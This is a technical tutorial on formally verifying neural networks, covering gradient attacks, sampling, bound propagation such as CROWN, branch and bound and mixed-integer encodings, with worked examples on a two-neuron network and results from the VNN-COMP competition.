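# Combining attacks, fast bounds, complete solvers and statistical tests to verify neural networks

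## What each kind of verification method can and cannot answer

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, with coefficients set by training. Verification ends with a proof if the property holds and an input that violates it if not, whereas testing only runs the network on some of the inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) trace the subject to a 2001 method for networks with a single hidden layer, and date the first work on less trivial networks to 2017. Since 2020 researchers have held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, in which verification tools run on shared problems.

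An early case from aviation shows why a proof is useful. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had run the whole system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are continuous, so the simulations would have missed any bad region lying between the tested points.

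No known method delivers a proof or a counterexample both quickly and every time, which is why working verifiers combine several.

### The query

A query has four parts: a network that computes a function f, a set X of inputs, a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a time limit. The property in question is

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) puts all the methods it surveys into this form. The competition uses the name "instance" for the same package (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). X is often a box, meaning that each input coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, and a few linear inequalities are usually enough to describe Y.

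The standard case is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that a classifier labels correctly. The classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score; call the correct one i*. Then

X = all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε,

Y = all y with y_i* > y_j for every other label j.

The first line allows every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. The second requires the correct label to keep the top score. A proof covers only the images in this neighbourhood of x₀, so checking a classifier's robustness on 100 images takes 100 queries. Other queries don't involve small disturbances. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues let X be a range of situations with the intruder directly ahead, and let Y exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory.

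Tools exchange queries in a standard format, VNN-LIB, which describes a counterexample instead of the property itself. The solver looks for an input that fits the description, so "unsat" in a competition table means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that it fails. A counterexample to robustness is an input for which at least one other label scores at least as high as i*, so the query lists these alternatives. Computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, but solvers often treat the same networks as functions on the real numbers, and the results can differ near a boundary. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that the first version of the format did not let users state which they meant. The new version requires every query to declare its numeric types.

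### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A query can end in one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds on all of X, "refuted" means that the method found a counterexample, and "unknown" means that it neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the input and looking at the output. A proof can't be checked this way, so trusting it means trusting the method and the code. The competition rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers rerun the network on the input it submitted. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct ones.

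A method is sound if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if it is sound and also decides every query it accepts, given enough time and memory. An incomplete method may return "unknown" no matter how long it runs.

The literature uses these words loosely. Bunel and colleagues call methods that can only refute "unsound", although such methods never give a false proof. Liu and colleagues allow an approximating solver to report "violated" when its estimate of the possible outputs extends outside Y, even if the true outputs stay inside. Such a report is not backed by an actual input, so readers should treat it as "unknown".

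A complete solver is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time and memory. Under a time limit, it can return "unknown" like any other method. Katz and colleagues' complete solver, for example, proved one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks and timed out on four.

### Why deciding is hard

Most of the theory concerns networks whose only nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every coordinate. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls a network a ReLU network if every layer's activation function is either ReLU or the identity function. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron. When its input z is positive, a ReLU neuron is active and outputs z. When z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0.

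Without ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function plus a constant, and checking a linear inequality over a box would be a linear programming problem, which computers solve in polynomial time. The same holds once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has up to about 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns never occur on a given X, because the inputs to many neurons keep the same sign throughout X. Only the unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign within X, require separate cases.

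A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the casework in general. Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, even when linear inequalities describe both X and Y. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

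Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of n clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", where a, b and c are true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to make all the clauses true at once. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute a negation as 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

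which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the clause values, and the sum reaches n exactly when every clause is true. A solver that could quickly decide whether any input brings the sum to n would solve 3-SAT just as quickly.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is ½, every clause comes out true, whatever the puzzle. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues attach to each input x the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, the requirement excludes nothing, not even x = ½, where the expression equals 0. Requiring the value to be exactly ε fixes this, because for ε below ½ only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it.

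Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified a problem with this encoding, which a later version of the Reluplex article fixes, and a second gap, which that version leaves open. The original proof of membership in NP relies on the unproved assumption that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one that takes little space to write down. Sälzer and Lange close this gap by using a different certificate, which specifies the linear piece on which each ReLU operates. This leaves a linear program, whose solutions have bounded size. The theorem therefore still holds, and the new proof also implies that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, so a method that shows many of them to be stable on X removes much of it.

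Restricting the shape of the network does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds random noise to every weight and bias to test whether hardness depends on precisely tuned weights that a trained network would be unlikely to have. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed this way. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and it leaves open how often hard cases occur.

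*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether the property holds for every x in X, as complete verifiers do, is coNP-complete. When the property is false, an input that violates it always serves as a short certificate, but few theorists expect every true property to have a short proof.

Proofs can take much longer as the set of inputs they cover grows. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one input point of one ACAS Xu network for increasing radii. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 (about four hours) at 0.1, so a tenfold larger radius made it about 2,400 times slower. These times come from a 2017 prototype and are dated, but the growth illustrates a point that Bunel and colleagues also make, that difficulty depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network. In another of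 the 2017 experiments, the general-purpose optimisation solver Gurobi finished three of eight simple queries in about a second each, and its logs showed that these were the ones it could solve without splitting into cases. It reached the four-hour limit on the other five.

### Four families of method

A method can handle this by giving up one of the two definite verdicts, giving up speed, or answering a different question. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete prover needs a search that takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one solves a simplified problem in polynomial time but is not guaranteed to give an answer. The rough running times below come from the online guide *Falsifiers and Verifiers* and are a practitioner's rules of thumb, not measurements.

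| Family | Definite verdicts it can return | Cost | What the absence of a definite verdict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or sampling: run the network on chosen inputs | Refuted | Seconds to minutes, even on large networks | Nothing certain: a counterexample may exist elsewhere in X |
| Incomplete proof: compute guaranteed limits on the outputs from a simplified network | Proved | Polynomial time; seconds to minutes on networks of reasonable size | The limits were too loose; the property may be true or false |
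| Complete solver: split the query into cases until every case has an answer | Proved or refuted | Exponential in the worst case; minutes to hours on small networks | Time or memory ran out; the property may be true or false |
| Statistical test: draw random inputs from a stated distribution | Refuted, if a draw happens to break the property | Grows with the rarity of the violations that the test must exclude | With a stated confidence, violations are rarer than some limit under that distribution; a counterexample may still exist |

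Attacks can close a query only when the property is false, and sound incomplete proofs can close it only when the property is true. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, and both methods are fast, so it makes sense to try both. A complete solver can handle either case but may take hours, so running it first wastes time on queries that an attack or a quick proof would have closed in seconds. For queries that the solver can't finish either, a statistical test can answer a weaker question about how probable a violation is.

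Two correct methods cannot return opposite definite verdicts on the same query, so the first "proved" or "refuted" settles it and the remaining methods need not run. If the tools are free of errors, the order in which they run affects only how long the work takes and which queries finish before the deadline. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits layer by layer, with branch and bound, which splits undecided queries into smaller ones. For smaller networks, it also uses an exact integer-programming formulation.

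If a proof attempt is undecided and an attack finds no counterexample, the verdict is still "unknown", because the verifier's bounds may be loose and the attack may also have missed a real counterexample. *Falsifiers and Verifiers* sensibly advises running an attack wherever a proof attempt is undecided, but a failed attack does not show, as the paper concludes, that the verifier was merely too cautious. The two failures might reasonably guide where to spend more computing time.

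### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show the methods at work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,

z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Bunel and colleagues use a similar two-neuron network as their running example. Both neurons here are unstable, because both z-values equal 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and −1 at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0.

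The network is small enough to solve by hand. Each ReLU contributes the larger of its input and 0, so y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2 on the box, and the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, though a verifier starts without this number.

The property to verify is that y is at most t for every input in the box. Setting t to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 gives four queries. The property is false at t = 1.5 and true at the other three values, and settling the four queries will require different methods.

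## Searching for counterexamples first

Most pipelines begin with an attack, a search for an input in X that breaks the property. If the attack misses a false query, the fast prover leaves it undecided and the complete solver has to handle it, so a good attack can save a lot of computation.

In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of searching for counterexamples first at Airbus. Their networks predict 81 stress values in an aircraft part from 216 loads. Each query asked whether changing each load by up to 5% could move any predicted stress by more than a set amount, and there was one query for each of 1,000 test points. On one network, an attack refuted 442 of the queries in 10.7 seconds. The complete solver took 267 seconds on the same queries and proved the other 558, so the attack had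 missed nothing. The attack also refuted every false query on a second network, trained for longer. However, these were research prototypes and nearly half the queries were false. Ducoffe and colleagues expect attacks to succeed less often on more robust networks.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), turns the search into a minimisation problem. It needs a margin, a number that is positive where the property holds and negative where it fails. For local robustness, the margin is the lead of the correct label i* over its closest rival:

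m(x) = the smallest value of f_i*(x) − f_j(x) over all other labels j.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and counts any x in X with m(x) ≤ 0 as a counterexample.

1. Pick a random starting point x in X.
2. Run the network on x. If the margin shows a violation, stop and return x.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin, which lists its slope in each input coordinate. The software that trains networks already does this, at the cost of a few runs.
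4. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the margin: x ← x − α · sign(∇m(x)).
5. Clip x to the input set: any coordinate that has left its allowed range returns to the nearest limit.
6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of iterations without a violation, restart from a new random point.

Step 4 uses only the sign of each slope and ignores its size. This makes sense on a box, because each coordinate has its own limits. If the margin were linear, its minimum would lie at the corner where every coordinate has moved as far as it can against its slope. Signed steps move every coordinate toward that corner at the same rate, even those with tiny slopes.

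We can run the attack on the two-neuron network from the previous section, whose property is y ≤ t, with t = 1.5 and a step of 0.5. The margin is t − y, so the attack lowers it by raising y. At the starting point (0.2, 0.1), z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.1, so both neurons are active and y = 0.4. As long as both stay active, y = 2x₁ and its gradient is (2, 0). The first step therefore leads to (0.7, 0.1), where y = 1.4. The second step would take x₁ to 1.2, but clipping brings it back to 1. At (1, 0.1), y = 2, which exceeds 1.5 and refutes the property.

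The same attack fails from (−0.5, 0.1). Both neurons are inactive there, so y is 0, the gradient is (0, 0) and the point never moves. This happens wherever x₁ < −|x₂|, which is a quarter of the box. From the rest of the box, the attack reaches y = 2 within four steps. A random start therefore fails with probability 1/4, and ten independent starts all fail with probability of about one in a million. In larger networks, the search can also stall at a local minimum of the margin, where every small move increases the margin. Restarts help there too.

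The steps in one attack run should add up to at least the width of X. Very small steps waste evaluations of the network, while a step as wide as X sends every coordinate with a nonzero slope to one of its limits, so the attack visits mostly corners. Ducoffe and colleagues used 20 iterations with a step of 0.01. If that step is in the units of their normalised loads, a run can travel 0.2, which is enough to cross the allowed range of any load with a magnitude of up to 2.

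A query with many outputs can fail in many ways, and an attack that follows the smallest margin pursues whichever rival output is closest at the moment. Ducoffe and colleagues instead attacked each of the 81 outputs separately, once upwards and once downwards, for up to 162 attacks per test point. Some outputs were much easier to break than others, and they suggest using this to guide attacks on later models. *SOCRATES* (2020) describes a platform for analysing neural networks. For properties that combine several conditions, the platform builds a loss function from the logical formula that a counterexample must satisfy. By default, it minimises this loss with L-BFGS-B, which estimates curvature from earlier gradients and keeps each coordinate within its limits.

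### Sampling without gradients

The simplest alternative is to draw inputs uniformly from X and run the network on each. If a fraction p of X violates the property, n independent draws all fail to find a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the small network with t = 1.5, about 14% of the square violates the property, so 20 draws all fail about 5% of the time.

Random draws are much less likely to hit rare violations. With t = 1.999, the output exceeds t almost only where x₁ > 0.9995, a strip that covers about 0.025% of the square. The probability that 3,000 draws all miss is then 0.99975³⁰⁰⁰, or about 47%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 12,000 draws. The change barely affects PGD, which still reaches y = 2 within four steps from three quarters of the starting points, because the slope leads towards the strip from far away.

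The gap between signed steps and random sampling widens with the number of inputs. Suppose the margin is linear in 3,072 pixel values, with equally steep slopes, and each pixel may move by up to ε. A signed step moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so all 3,072 changes add up. In a random sample, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is about 32 times that of moving a single pixel by ε, or roughly 1% of the signed step's effect. Real margins aren't linear, but within a small neighbourhood they are often close enough for the comparison to be useful.

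Two tools from Vanderbilt University in the 2026 competition allow a nearly direct comparison of sampling and PGD. NNV begins by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, while its successor n2v uses PGD. On CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have 3,072 inputs, Ladner and colleagues report 12 counterexamples for NNV and 32 for n2v. On Tiny ImageNet, with 9,408 inputs, the counts are 10 and 35. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, they are almost equal, at 645 and 644. The tools also use different proof methods, which may find counterexamples too, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

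Random samples leave gaps and clusters. A Sobol sequence is a list of points constructed to fill a box more evenly, a property called low discrepancy. In any single coordinate, exactly one of its first 2ᵏ points falls in each of 2ᵏ equal intervals. For t = 1.999, this guarantees a counterexample among the first 4,096 points, because the last of 4,096 intervals for x₁ lies entirely inside the violating strip. The same number of uniform random draws would miss the strip about 36% of the time. But the guarantee depends on the strip running right across the square. With 30 inputs, halving each input's range creates more than a billion cells, too many to sample every one in practice.

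*SobolBox* (Das, 2026) uses Sobol points to estimate the extremes of a network's outputs. Like an earlier tool by Das (2025), it treats the network as a black box and needs no GPU. The version in the 2026 competition first runs the network on the Sobol points and stops if one of them is a counterexample. Otherwise it refines the inputs with the most extreme outputs, using particle swarm optimisation to move a group of candidate points around the whole box and L-BFGS-B to improve points locally. It then searches near the refined points for violations. It can also return "unsat" if the output ranges it has found exclude a violation. Those ranges come only from inputs it has tried, so a pipeline should treat this answer as "unknown".

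In the small network, starting from the best samples keeps the local search out of the flat quarter. SobolBox is based on the assumption that violations are most likely near the extremes of the outputs. This is safe for a property such as y ≤ t, because if any input gives y > t, the input with the largest y does too. It is less safe for robustness, because the margin is a difference between two scores, and the input that maximises a rival label's score may raise the correct label's score even more.

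SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, runs PGD and then bound propagation. All its counterexamples come from PGD, so its results provide a PGD baseline for the other tools. The table gives the number of counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues credit to each tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Best tool | PGD (SuperSimple) | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
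| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Distribution shift (distorted digits) | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | did not enter |

SobolBox did better than PGD on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. In the logic puzzles, every input of a counterexample must be 0 or 1, and SobolBox has a separate mode that rounds its samples, which probably explains its result of 49. On the sentence classifiers, PGD found all the counterexamples and SobolBox found less than a third. The limit of 20 seconds per query may be part of the reason, since SobolBox typically took over a minute on ACAS Xu queries that it did not refute. Both methods found all eight violations in the distribution-shift networks, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain the difference between them.

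SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples across the regular track, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. That is a strong result for such a simple attack, although 662 of the 1,007 came from the sentence classifiers.

SoundnessBench was designed to be the exception. Zhou and colleagues trained its networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They found that attacks located a planted input more easily when the error there was large, so their training stops rewarding the error once the wrong label leads by a small amount. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could still find. In the competition, PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN, which also splits queries into cases, found 45. Few networks outside a benchmark will have counterexamples hidden on purpose, but training against attacks is common and removes the violations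 that attacks find easily.

### What a failed attack is worth, and how long to try

A failed attack leaves the verdict at "unknown", but the smallest margin it found is still useful. Call it M. A real input attains M, so the true minimum over X can't be larger. A prover works from the other side and computes a guaranteed lower limit L, which gives

L ≤ true minimum margin ≤ M.

In the small network with t = 2.5, an attack that reaches y = 2 leaves M = 0.5, so a prover has some room for error. With t = 2.001, the same attack leaves M = 0.001, and a proof must bound y to within a thousandth. A query with a small M is therefore likely to be hard, whether the property is true or false. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) uses the attack margin as one of several features to predict whether a solver will run out of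 time.

An attack's budget is the number of iterations per start and the number of restarts. Another restart is worth running if its chance of success times the solver time a success would save is greater than the time the restart takes. In the Airbus case, when Ducoffe and colleagues left out the attack, the fast prover passed 446 queries to the complete solver, 442 of them false, and the whole run took 267 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per remaining query. The attack took about 0.01 seconds per query. A success rate of 2% would have been enough to save time overall, and the attack succeeded on 44% of queries.

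Each failed restart makes it more likely that the property is true or that its violations are hard to reach, so the chance of success falls. How quickly it falls varies greatly between queries. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) applied a gradient-free sampling search to one ACAS Xu property on a series of networks. The search needed 36 samples on one network and 69,740 on another, where 4 of 100 runs still found nothing. A search limit tuned on easy queries will miss such cases, while one large enough for them wastes time on every query whose property is true. Ducoffe and colleagues looked for a compromise by comparing the number of points refuted with the total attack time for different numbers of iterations. That seems the sensible approach, provided that the trial queries resemble the real ones.

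Some searches use far more computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of one image-classifier benchmark removed every image on which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, which takes up to 100,000 gradient steps per image. In the 2026 competition, no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 remaining queries. Searching this much makes sense when building a benchmark, but as the first stage of a pipeline it could easily take more computation than the proof it was meant to avoid.

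### Attacks inside complete solvers

An attack can also start from a more promising input than a random one. VeriNet, a complete solver that Kaulen, König and Hoos describe, replaces the network with a simplified linear model that allows every output the real network can produce and some that it can't. It then runs a linear-programming solver on the model. If the model allows no violation, the property holds. Otherwise, the linear-programming solver returns a candidate input that violates the property in the simplified model but may not violate it in the real network.

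VeriNet starts a gradient-based local search on the real network from this candidate. If the search finds a genuine violation, that violation refutes the query. If it doesn't, VeriNet splits the problem and adds each part's split conditions to its linear program. Each part can then yield a new candidate, so the solver keeps searching for counterexamples in places the first random starts may have missed.

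## Proving the property: fast bounds, then complete search

When the attack finds nothing, the next stage tries to prove the property by showing that L, the guaranteed lower limit on the margin, is positive. In the small network, where the margin is t − y, any guaranteed upper limit U on y gives L = t − U, and the property y ≤ t holds if U is at most t. The attack has already refuted t = 1.5. The other three queries, t = 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, each require a smaller U than the one before, and a method that takes more computation.

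In practice, a property often combines several conditions, such as the correct label having to score higher than each of nine others. Bunel and colleagues append layers to the network that turn the property into a single output, which is positive exactly where the property holds. The prover then only has to bound that output from below.

### Interval propagation

The fastest proof method computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time, starting from the ranges of the inputs. If a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, then z is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives the smallest z. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the next layer starts from these new ranges. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

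In the small network, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound proves the property for t = 4.5 but leaves it unknown for t = 3.5 and t = 2.5.

The limit of 4 is twice the true maximum because no input makes both neurons large at once. z₁ equals 2 only if x₂ is 1, and z₂ equals 2 only if x₂ is −1. Interval propagation keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both depend on x₂. In a deep network, every layer adds more error of this kind.

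### Linear relaxation with CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with a linear function of the inputs. Stable neurons cause no difficulty: if l ≥ 0 the ReLU outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0. For an unstable neuron, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

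αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN works backwards through the network:

1. Compute limits l and u for the input of every hidden neuron. These are the intermediate bounds. They can come from interval propagation or from running CROWN itself on the earlier layers.
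2. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
3. Replace each ReLU with a line: the upper line if its coefficient is positive, the lower line if it is negative.
4. Write each z in terms of the layer before, and repeat step 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box, which only requires setting each input to one of its two limits.

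For the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval propagation could not exploit. The limit of 3 proves the property for t = 3.5 but leaves t = 2.5 undecided, because L = −0.5 even though the true minimum margin is +0.5.

The final limit depends on how tight the intermediate bounds are. If the first step had produced limits of −4 and 4, which are correct but twice as wide as necessary, the upper line would be z/2 + 2 and the final limit would be 5, which is worse than the result from intervals.

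Zhang and colleagues used the first version of the method to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. The method also works for smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, if suitable lines can be found above and below the curve.

### Choosing the slopes: α-CROWN

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely and affects the result whenever step 3 uses a lower line. The upper limit of 3 on y above uses no lower line, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so changing α cannot improve it.

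The lower limit on y depends on the slope α. If both neurons use the same slope, y ≥ α(z₁ + z₂) = 2αx₁, which has a minimum of −2α on the box. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel, so α = ½ and y ≥ −1. With α = 0 the limit is 0, which is the true minimum. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, and with it Zhang and colleagues certified robustness at distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. The lower slopes matter a good deal in practice because a margin such as f_i* − f_j usually gives some neurons positive coefficients and others negative ones.

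α-CROWN turns the slopes into adjustable parameters. It computes the bound, finds how the bound changes with each α, moves every α a little in the direction that tightens the bound, returns any value outside [0, 1] to the nearest end, and repeats. The procedure looks much like the PGD attack, with slopes in place of inputs. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps.

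A linear-programming solver doesn't need this tuning because it imposes both extreme lower lines at once, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together with the upper line, they enclose the ReLU in a triangle. But *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that such solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs), whereas bound propagation uses the same matrix operations as ordinary network training. On the small network, the triangles also give an upper limit of 3. Both methods relax the neurons one at a time, which is not enough to prove the property for t = 2.5.

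### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided query into cases in which the relaxation is tighter. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier complete solvers, Reluplex among them, are special cases of it. For a ReLU network, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. Select an open subproblem from a list. At first the list contains only the original query.
2. Choose an unstable neuron and split the subproblem into two, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. The neuron outputs 0 in the first and z in the second, so neither case needs a relaxation for it.
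3. Bound the margin in each part.
4. Prune every part whose bound proves the property. Put the others on the list.
5. Run the network on a promising input from each remaining part, such as the one that minimises the relaxed margin. If it violates the property, stop with "refuted".
6. If the list is empty, stop with "proved". Otherwise go back to step 1, or return "unknown" if time has run out.

For t = 2.5 the search needs five bounds, including the one that has already failed:

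| Case | Output on this case | Upper limit on y | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) | 3 | Split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | ReLU(z₂) | 2 | Prune |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + ReLU(z₂) | 3 | Split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ | 2 | Prune |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | Prune |

The third row needs a second split because one relaxation remains. It gives the bound y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The second split removes this relaxation, so all parts have an upper bound of 2 and the query is closed.

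The number of queries that reach complete search varies widely. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers, using an attack first, then fast bounds, then branch and bound. On one CIFAR-10 network, branch and bound proved the property for only 20 of the 60 queries that the tool solved. On a Tiny ImageNet network, it did so for 117 of 130.

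A solver can also split the input box instead of the neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but poorly for images. Halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 pixel values once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Bunel and colleagues therefore developed a rule for choosing which neurons to split in convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

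Input splitting can fail to prove a true property when the margin is zero, as happens with the small network at t = 2. The table above still proves the property there, because all the pruned cases have a limit of exactly 2. Splitting the input into smaller boxes never proves it, because for a box with sides a and b and upper corner (1, 1), the linear relaxation gives 2 + ab/(a + b) at that corner, which exceeds 2 however small the box is. If the true minimum margin is positive, boxes of some finite size are enough, but a small margin may require a great many of them.

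### Split constraints and completeness

A split makes one neuron linear and restricts the inputs to those that satisfy z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0. Plain CROWN uses only the first effect, because step 5 maximises over the whole box.

Ignoring the restriction can make a bound much too loose. For example, the small network's box allows x₁ = 1. But where both neurons are inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, and adding these inequalities gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ can be at most 0.

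β-CROWN recovers this information without a linear-programming solver. It attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to every split. Since z₁ and z₂ are at most 0 in this case, subtracting βz can only increase an expression, so

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂

for every choice of nonnegative multipliers. With both set to 0, the right-hand side is x₁ and the limit over the box is 1. With both set to ½, everything cancels and the limit is 0. β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps, together with the slopes α, and again every permitted value gives a correct bound. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions built on linear programming, on a common set of CIFAR-10 queries.

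The restrictions matter for completeness too. Once the solver has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear on each remaining part, so minimising its margin subject to the box and split constraints is a linear program. With the best multipliers, β-CROWN's bound equals the exact minimum of that program. Either this minimum proves the property on the part, or the input that attains it is a real counterexample. Some combinations of splits contradict each other. For these, the multipliers can raise the bound as high as necessary to prune the part, whereas a method that ignored the constraints might be unable to prove or refute the property there.

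With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ such parts, so the search always ends. This argument assumes that the solver finds the best multipliers, at least on fully split parts. An implementation that stops after a few gradient steps needs a fallback for those parts, such as an exact linear program. The argument also fails for sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid stays curved after each split, so no fixed number of splits makes the network linear.

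### The mixed-integer encoding

The same case distinction can go to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Let a be the output of an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, and introduce a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1. Bunel and colleagues give this encoding, which they take from earlier work by Tjeng and Tedrake:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 0, the first and third conditions force a = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. With δ = 1, the second and fourth force a = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The remaining conditions, for the layers, the box and the property, are all linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers such as Gurobi build on decades of engineering for this type of problem.

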